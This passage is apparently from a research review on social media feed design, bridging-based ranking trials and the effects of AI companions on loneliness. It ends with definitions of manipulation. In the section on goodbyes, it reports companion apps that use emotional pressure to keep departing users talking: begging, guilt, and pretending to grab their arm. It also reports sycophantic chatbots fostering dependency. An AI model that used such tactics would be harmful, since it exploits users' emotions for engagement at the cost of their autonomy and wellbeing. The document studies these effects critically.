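The ban has therefore not yet tested Haidt's claim about whole generations, because teenagers as a group have not left social media. With their use stable, the ban is unlikely to have changed their mental health, and any change in surveys over the same months more likely has another cause. Enforcement may tighten, and the ban may have a larger effect on children who are now seven or eight and do not yet have accounts. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that the age at which children start, along with parents and schools, may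 matter as much as restricting access. But parents who make their children wait probably differ from other parents in many ways.

### Changing one feature at a time

None of this evidence isolates persuasive design. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the notifications and the endless feed, but also party invitations, political rows, adverts, a support group and a marketplace. If they feel better, any of these losses could be the reason, and if they feel no different, the effects of losing a harmful feature and a helpful one may have cancelled out. To test the design, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest of the app the same.

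The notification trial by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues comes close to testing this question. Batching notifications improved people's mood and attention, which suggests that constant interruption does some harm, although the trial relied on self-reports.

Milli's team also compared two versions of one feed and found mixed effects on mood, but these were immediate reactions to a few tweets and may not lead to lasting change.

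Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, hoping to ease the pressure on young users. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, the company saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing. It later let users hide the counts. The test left the photographs in place, and these may matter more than the like counts if comparison with other people's lives makes users unhappy, as the study of Facebook at colleges suggests.

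## Can social feeds reward cooperation without losing users?

Instagram hid like counts without changing the order of posts. Other experiments have changed the order to test whether a feed can reduce hostility between political opponents and still keep its users. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who has tested such feeds, says there is "little value" in an algorithm that could improve discussion "if users just leave the platform" (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, 2026).

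### Ranking by approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposed sides both value. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe its aim as more understanding and trust across divides, rather than agreement. Opponents can still disagree about abortion or taxes, but the feed should stop favouring posts that insult the other side. Bridging differs from simply showing people more of their opponents' posts, which some research suggests can make relations worse.

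The simplest method in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) is max-min agreement, which scores a post by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose a feed has two posts about a flood, one mocking the Republican governor's response and the other describing neighbours from both parties filling sandbags.

| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Average | Bridging score |
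|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking the governor | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Filling sandbags | 25% | 20% | 22.5% | 20% |

A feed that ranks by likes shows Democrats the mocking post first, and shows it first to everyone if the feed uses average likes. Ranking by the bridging score puts the post about sandbags first.

Few companies would ignore engagement, so a realistic feed would add the two scores. If it multiplies the bridging score by a weight w, the mocking post scores 0.60 + 0.04w for a Democrat and the sandbag post scores 0.25 + 0.20w. The order changes only when w is above about 2.2, so a small weight on bridging would change very little. Another weakness of the bridging score is that a puppy photo that half of each party likes would beat both posts, so a feed could become friendlier just by dropping politics.

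The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write notes to correct misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the feature, describes an algorithm that estimates how much of a note's support comes from people whose views it suits, and scores the note on the remaining support. In 2021, Meta began using approval from diverse users to rank comments. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta's internal experiments had found that this reduced polarising content and views of bullying comments.

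### How language models label posts

A new post has no likes from either side yet, and outside researchers can rarely see who liked what. A language model can instead estimate from the text how people will react. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings, three of which they chose through a competition.

A ranking called Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would each find a post. A post had to score at least 3 with both, and the lower score counted, as in the flood example. The ranking then replaced the political posts in a user's feed with posts that passed this test, which avoids the puppy problem. The team did not systematically check the model's estimates.

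Two other rankings used classifiers that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had trained on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. "Uprank Bridging" moved a post up if it scored well for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team dropped nuance from this list because its classifier mostly detected long comments. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used the same positive qualities but also subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.

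Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts in each feed, mainly with posts that GPT-4o labelled as politically surprising, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News inserted stories matched to the user's interests, drawn from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray's team randomly assigned them to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order.

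The researchers measured partisan hostility by asking how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends in each party. They then calculated the gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other. Across the five rankings, this gap shrank by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the controls, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 0.05. On the warmth scale alone, the gap averaged 40 points and fell by 1.5. That would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which narrows the gap but doesn't clearly make them more cooperative.

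The table compares each ranking with the control group.

| Ranking | Partisan hostility (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | User experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | −0.064 |
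| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.010 |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced hostility by a statistically significant amount. "Diverse Approval", the closest to the original idea of bridging, had the smallest effect on hostility and cut time on X by half a minute a day. The differences between the rankings' effects on hostility could be due to chance, but the trial provides little evidence that bipartisan appeal matters most.

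Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They describe these figures as averages across all five rankings, which is probably a mistake. Their supplement gives almost identical figures for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, and a simple average of the five rows above gives a gain on X of only 0.13 minutes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team writes that it does not know why X differed from the other platforms.

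These changes are small in absolute terms, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook through the extension. A loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7% of that, which a company that depends on advertising would notice. The results therefore support the claim that a platform can make its feed less divisive without reducing the time users spend on it, but not that this is the usual result.

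Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Reading more political news may be unpleasant even when it makes people less hostile.

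The trial found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. A wellbeing gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook is unlikely, given the margin of error. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### Desktop feeds, drop-out and pooled results

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on a computer, so participants' phones showed the usual feeds. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day across the three platforms, yet half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For many of them, the new ranking affected only a small part of what they saw. The extension also couldn't measure whether people who spent less time on Facebook on their computers made up for it on their phones.

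Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Response rates were similar with and without the new rankings, so drop-out probably did not cause the difference in hostility. But people who keep a research extension for months may not be typical users. The whole study lasted six months, and participants had used their new feeds for three to four months by the final survey.

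The researchers decided in advance to combine the five rankings, because each one alone had too few users to reveal a small effect reliably. This was reasonable, but the headline result is therefore an average of quite different designs, which no platform would adopt together. The fall in hostility was also one of ten main outcomes, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Among people who had not been using X before the trial, hostility fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

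Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could achieve more by changing the ranking for everyone. The change would reach phones, people who became less hostile would share less hostile material, and politicians, journalists and other authors would have a reason to write differently. The point about phones is the strongest, because the trial changed so little of what people saw. The other two effects are plausible, but a trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot measure them.

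### What other feed experiments found

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score political posts on X for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The 1,256 participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, some saw far fewer flagged posts and others saw more, and each of these groups had its own control group.

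People who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder. The result is more convincing because the effect ran both ways. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Time spent on X and the number of likes and reposts did not change significantly.

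Stray's team compares its 1.5-point result with Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi's figure covers only warmth towards opponents, while Stray's also counts people cooling towards their own side. Piccardi's team had asked participants to use X only in a web browser, so the new ranking covered most of what they saw there, which may explain the larger effect. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

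William Brady and colleagues ran their experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, so they didn't need browser extensions. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the eight-week study of 2,000 American users around the 2024 election. Participants saw posts ranked by predicted engagement, sorted from newest to oldest, or ranked to reduce the influence of extreme users.

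After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the newest-first feed, and its users thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party. Users of the alternative feed saw less outrage and enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The reason is less clear because accounts of how the alternative feed worked differ. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says it made no judgment about content, but according to Northwestern University, it also demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

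Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen ran a more artificial test in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), and published a fuller version in 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on short arguments about topics such as religion and content moderation. The researchers used these votes to build three-post feeds for another 1,000 people, and asked those people for their opinions before and after reading. Feeds of posts popular with the reader's own political side got the most upvotes and seemed the most insightful, but left opinions further apart than any other feed.

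Bridging did better than those personalised feeds, but no better than random selection. When the researchers drew groups of 100 people from each condition, the bridging group converged more than the personalised group 65% of the time, but more than a group that had read random posts only 35% of the time. The scoring rule may partly explain this. It favoured posts with the most equal numbers of upvotes from liberals and conservatives, so a post upvoted by 5% of each side would rank above one upvoted by 60% of liberals and 50% of conservatives.

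Larger experiments with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation. This was the same collaboration that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. Its researchers tried showing the newest posts first, removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political adverts. People who got the newest posts first spent much less time on the platforms.

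These null results are good evidence against some simple remedies, but they don't contradict the newer studies. None of the changes depended on whether a post was constructive or hostile, and a newest-first feed can contain plenty of hostility. Removing an algorithm also may not undo the influence it has already had. Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, describes an experiment in which switching on X's algorithm moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, possibly because people keep following accounts they found through it.

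### Did anyone behave differently?

These experiments measured attitudes, beliefs and use of the platform. None measured an act of cooperation, such as working with an opponent or, as in the AI fundraising experiment, giving money. Piccardi's team found no significant change in how much people posted or replied, and Brady's found none in what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in Brady's study engaged with toxic posts to begin with, so most users had little hostile behaviour to reduce. Stray's team collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants but has not yet analysed the text. The closest evidence of a change in behaviour comes from Meta's internal experiments, which also found fewer violations of its rules. Meta reported these results itself, and they don't show that anyone became more cooperative.

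The three trials on live platforms did not reward authors for writing differently either. They changed what only a few thousand readers saw, so a politician who wrote something conciliatory gained almost no extra audience. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on readers misses how authors learn from ranking what will spread. There is some evidence that they do. In a 2021 study of Twitter, Brady and colleagues found that people whose outraged posts had attracted more likes and shares than usual went on to express more outrage.

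Community Notes rewards writers for appealing to both sides, because notes that don't are never shown. Meta also reported gains from promoting users whose earlier posts had won approval from diverse people. Such rules could reward conciliatory writing, but writers would also learn to exploit them. If Jigsaw had kept the faulty nuance classifier in its rankings and a platform had adopted them, writers would have had an incentive to make their comments longer rather than fairer.

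MySky, an optional Bluesky feed that gives weight to whether posts seem constructive, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). This shows that some people will choose such a feed, but they may already have been less fond of political fights than most. To learn whether the feed changes how people write, its makers would need to randomly assign whole communities to different rankings, so that the change affects authors and their readers together.

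## Do AI companions help or harm the people who use them?

An AI companion can take another person's place in a conversation, whereas a social feed mostly passes on what other people have written. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not sold as companions.

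### What makes a companion rewarding

An AI companion replies at any hour, while a friend may be asleep, busy or unwilling to hear about the same bad day again. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 18 American users, many of whom said that this availability and the lack of judgment made it easier to open up. One man who had lost his partner talked to a celebrity character whose positive replies reminded him of her.

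Companions also offer validation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people said they wanted understanding and encouragement much more from friends and family than from AI. But when another group discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, they rated an agreeable version well above a neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for building them up (by 0.73). They rated the agreeable version's information as no more useful.

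Feeling heard seems to matter most in relieving loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard explained more of the relief people got from a conversation than the chatbot's general competence did.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations may matter less than companies assume. In a four-week trial, Kirk's team gave only some participants a chatbot that could access their earlier conversations. This made almost no difference to how much people liked the chatbot. People also tended to think a friendly chatbot remembered them even when it had no memory. But four weeks of short chats leave little to remember, and memory might matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

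### Practice or substitute?

One hypothesis is that AI companions let people practise difficult conversations. A shy person can rehearse one with a companion, find that nothing terrible happens, and then have it with the person concerned. Some of Yuan's interviewees rehearsed this way before talking to a supervisor at work, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

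The rival hypothesis is that an AI companion replaces contact with friends, because it takes up the time or meets the need that would otherwise have led someone to seek them out. Present bias makes this plausible, because phoning a friend takes some effort now, while a companion gives comfort immediately and takes almost no effort. Talayeh Aledavood, one of Yuan's co-authors, told the university that this makes human relationships seem more demanding, until "people stop reaching out".

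Users should spend more time with other people in the following months if AI companions give them practice at socialising, and less if companions replace human company. A companion might also do neither, and just be a pleasant way to spend half an hour. Loneliness scores alone can't show which is happening, because someone might feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. The effect may differ between a shy student and a recently divorced man who has stopped answering his phone.

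### Less lonely after a conversation

The best evidence that AI companions help people comes from how they feel in the minutes after a chat. In one of De Freitas's experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a further study, which lasted a week, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and felt less lonely after these chats throughout the study.

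These results show relief from loneliness, but someone could get the same relief every evening and still wake up just as lonely. The human partner in the comparison was also a stranger met for only one conversation. This comparison understates what human contact can offer, because the main value of meeting someone is often that you may see them again.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. But real peers usually do meet, so a fair comparison should probably include that meeting.

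There is too little evidence to say much about how AI companions affect older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 people. It estimated that loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large improvement or a large worsening. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which those with an AI care robot became less lonely and less depressed than those without one. However, the robot also restores people's daily routines, which makes it quite different from a chat app.

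### Why heavier users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked).

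People who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier and spent less time with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning that they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not its length, so these results don't show that chatbots make people lonely, although news reports often presented them as evidence of this. If a participant's marriage broke down in the second week, she might become lonelier, see fewer of the couple's friends, and talk to ChatGPT late into the night. The data would show heavy use alongside growing loneliness even if the chatbot had helped her. Fang's team adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the marriage broke down after that.

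The assigned conditions made little difference. With daily use held constant, people assigned either voice finished less lonely than those assigned text, but by no more than about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Even that difference is doubtful, because the conditions changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference where there was none. A later revision of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one for a month was better or worse than not using one.

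A study of Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, has the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Just under 12% said they used the service mainly for companionship, but about half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats involved emotional or social support.

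At first sight, intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. But among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower wellbeing, especially if they had come for companionship. People who disclosed more sensitive information also had lower wellbeing, whereas disclosure between people is usually associated with higher wellbeing. This may mean that confiding in software does not help, or that people with worse problems have more to disclose. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the word "worsen" in the headline overstates the findings.

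*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, followed users for about a year. Of 1,182 people, 439 answered a second survey, and 108 of these had stopped using Character.AI. In that survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The substitution hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the link is weak. One standard deviation more use was associated with 0.17 less in-person contact, and each unit of contact with about 0.14 more wellbeing, so the association between use and wellbeing through contact is only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.17 × 0.14). The study also measured use, contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the pattern could instead come from people who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot.

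In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which made it easier to tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. When people's use of chatbots for company rose, they later felt more emotionally isolated, but that result rests on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but their chatbot use did not clearly predict later disconnection. Loneliness therefore probably causes some chatbot use, and the evidence that chatbot use causes loneliness is weaker.

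### Replika users' posts before and after

Yuan's team identified 1,984 Reddit users who mentioned having a Replika, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, and compared their posts from the year before they first wrote in a Replika forum with their posts from the year after. The team matched these users with people who had posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or in general forums about films and cute animals.

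The Replika users wrote more about relationships. The share of their posts that software classified as lonely also rose, by about half a percentage point more than in any comparison group, and the share suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. These changes would be worrying if Replika had caused them. The paper uses methods meant to isolate Replika's effect, but matching people on their earlier posts cannot account for events that happen just as they join. Many interviewees had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up, and a break-up would affect both the decision to download Replika and the next year's posts.

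The measure has problems too. Someone who joins a forum about AI companions has a new reason to write about loneliness, and the software had learned to recognise lonely posts from a forum for lonely people. In February 2023, near the start of the period from which the researchers drew their users, the company removed Replika's erotic role-play feature. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users responded with something like grief. Some of the distress in the posts may therefore have come from losing a companion, or part of one, which is a real harm but different from harm caused by using one.

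### When researchers choose the companion's personality

Kirk's four-week trial comes closest to testing a companion's design by experiment. Its 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the language model's internal calculations, to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Adding the vector produced warmth, jokes, claims of feelings and questions about the user's life, and subtracting it produced cool, formal replies. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five settings for the month.

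At first, people found the warmer chatbots more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warmer chatbots said they felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. This resembles Berridge's distinction between wanting and enjoying, although the study measured both with questionnaires. People found the moderately warm setting most appealing, and the warmest setting put them off.

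The month of chatbot use had no detectable benefit for wellbeing. People had the same emotional health whether their chatbot was warm or cool, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations, and nearly the same levels of loneliness and social connection. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference may be due more to the benefits of an absorbing argument than to harm from talking about feelings.

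Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But the researchers had sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking each went up or down, so about a quarter would have landed in each group if both had varied at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

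Ibrahim's team tested agreement instead of warmth. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or didn't use a chatbot. People who used the agreeable chatbot became nearly as willing to take a problem to it as to friends or family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot, but they spent just as much time with other people.

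The agreeable chatbot seems to have changed the standard by which people judged their friends, but not how often they saw them within the three weeks. The drop in satisfaction was small and was an exploratory result. It is hard to say whether dissatisfaction leads to withdrawal, because someone who feels poorly understood may give up on a friend or may tell the friend how they feel.

### Two weeks without AI

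Researchers can also test for substitution by taking the chatbot away, as they have done with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw people in person more often. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood and wellbeing did not clearly change.

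Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a companion, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Asked what had changed, some said they had turned to relatives for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. Chatbots might therefore displace human contact without offering any company, simply by answering questions that people used to ask each other. But only about 8% of the two-week group mentioned such a change, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

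The effect is about the size of those in the Facebook trials, and expectations may again account for some of it. The two-week group later reported using AI much less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference. If they exaggerated that change, they may have exaggerated other changes too. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group's bonus for complying was under $6 and the two-week group's was $80.

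Zhao's result is compatible with Ibrahim's because the two studies tested different changes. Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot and varied only how it replied. Zhao and colleagues took ChatGPT away from people who already used it in their daily lives, and loneliness fell more among those who had used it for longer. Repeating Zhao's experiment with people who use Replika or Character.AI every night would be useful. Without the companion, they might see their friends more, or they might have nobody to call and just miss it. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which people used or gave up such a companion for several months.

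### What happens when users say goodbye

Whatever AI companions do for loneliness on average, some of their replies serve the company more than the user. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas's team studied the moment when users try to leave. Across three datasets, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones, so an app can often tell that a user is about to go.

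The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, said goodbye, and classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure, with rates of 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, never used it. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", so the figures describe how the apps respond, not how often real users get such replies. They also don't show that anyone designed the apps to apply pressure. A chatbot could pick it up without instructions by imitating romantic fiction, or because a company trained it on long conversations.

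To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

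| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

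The paper's headline figure, that these replies raised engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages after the most effective reply, where the baseline was close to zero. The same reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer. This is not much for one evening, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, and another such reply might follow the first.

More importantly, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer after any of the five kinds of reply. Those who got the hint of something more were curious, and some of those who got the pushier replies wrote back in annoyance. Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

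The table suggests that the cruder versions of this behaviour would make users stop using the companion. But the hint that kept people in the conversation longest did not make them more inclined to quit, so a company that tests replies for both engagement and retention would keep it. One limitation is that the participants were paid, had no pressing reason to leave, and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Someone who really wants to go may be harder to delay.

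### Companions designed to send people elsewhere

Flourish is a popular companion app that lets people leave. Its chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief check-ins and suggests coping strategies drawn from research on wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial with 486 students at three American colleges. One group got the app and was told to use it at least twice a week, while the other continued with whatever support their college already offered. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a wellness companion improved students' emotional and general wellbeing in a six-week trial, apparently the same one.

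This is the most encouraging result for a companion over more than a few days, and it differs from Kirk's finding of no benefit. One reason may be that Flourish teaches people things to do, whereas Kirk's chatbots only talked. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver a specific therapy than for those that offer company, which would fit this explanation. The comparison groups also differed. Flourish's control group got nothing new, so the app users' scores could have risen because they hoped it would help. In Kirk's main trial, everyone had a chatbot. Feeling better also does not show that students saw more of their friends, slept longer or exercised.

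Ordinary chatbots already sometimes encourage users to spend time with other people. In Fang's trial, the text version of ChatGPT suggested a social activity in about 15% of its messages and mentioned the value of human connection in 23%. The trial did not randomise these suggestions, so it is unknown whether anyone acted on them. Advice to see friends is easy to ignore, and may be painful for someone who has none. A companion could do more by helping to write an invitation, or by asking afterwards how a dinner went, much as an AI coach follows up on a missed walk. No trial seems to have tested such a companion by counting how often its users met other people.

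Such a companion would make less money when it succeeded, because users who spend the evening with friends see no adverts and buy no extras. Of the six apps De Freitas's team examined, only Flourish, a public benefit corporation, sold no premium features. A flat subscription would weaken the conflict, since a company can profit from subscribers who rarely use its product, as the gyms in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study did. But the company would still need them to keep paying, and someone who no longer feels lonely may cancel.

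## When does steering people toward good behaviour become manipulation?

An AI companion that got someone to see more of their friends would still be steering them, and they might object to its methods. It could remind them of a friend's birthday, or it could act hurt until they called. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it is justified anyway (Sunstein, 2016, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*).

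### Three definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert here if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. An app that learned when a user felt loneliest and made its sales offers then would be a clear case. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people call them manipulative too.

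In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to think a choice over. This definition covers open pressure as well as hidden tricks, but it is hard to say what counts as "sufficiently". Dressing smartly for a job interview, for example, hardly appeals to the interviewer's reflection, yet few people would call it manipulation.

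*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, as the influencer sees them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A doctor who frightens a patient about a danger the doctor believes is real and serious is therefore not manipulating them. The definition works less well for nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not involve false beliefs or misplaced feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle revised the theory in 2025 to cover pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

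### Four cases

The three definitions give different verdicts on tools that encourage good behaviour.

| Case | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness? | Too little appeal to reflection? | Faulty belief, desire or emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A streak that works through fear of loss | Not if the user understands it | Often | If the fear is out of proportion |
| A coach that is warm only when the user complies | Only if the user hasn't noticed | Yes | Yes, if it causes misplaced guilt |
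| A companion that urges a call to a friend | No | No | No, unless it exaggerates |
| A fundraising chatbot that uses true facts | If it conceals its purpose | Probably not | If its choice of facts misleads |

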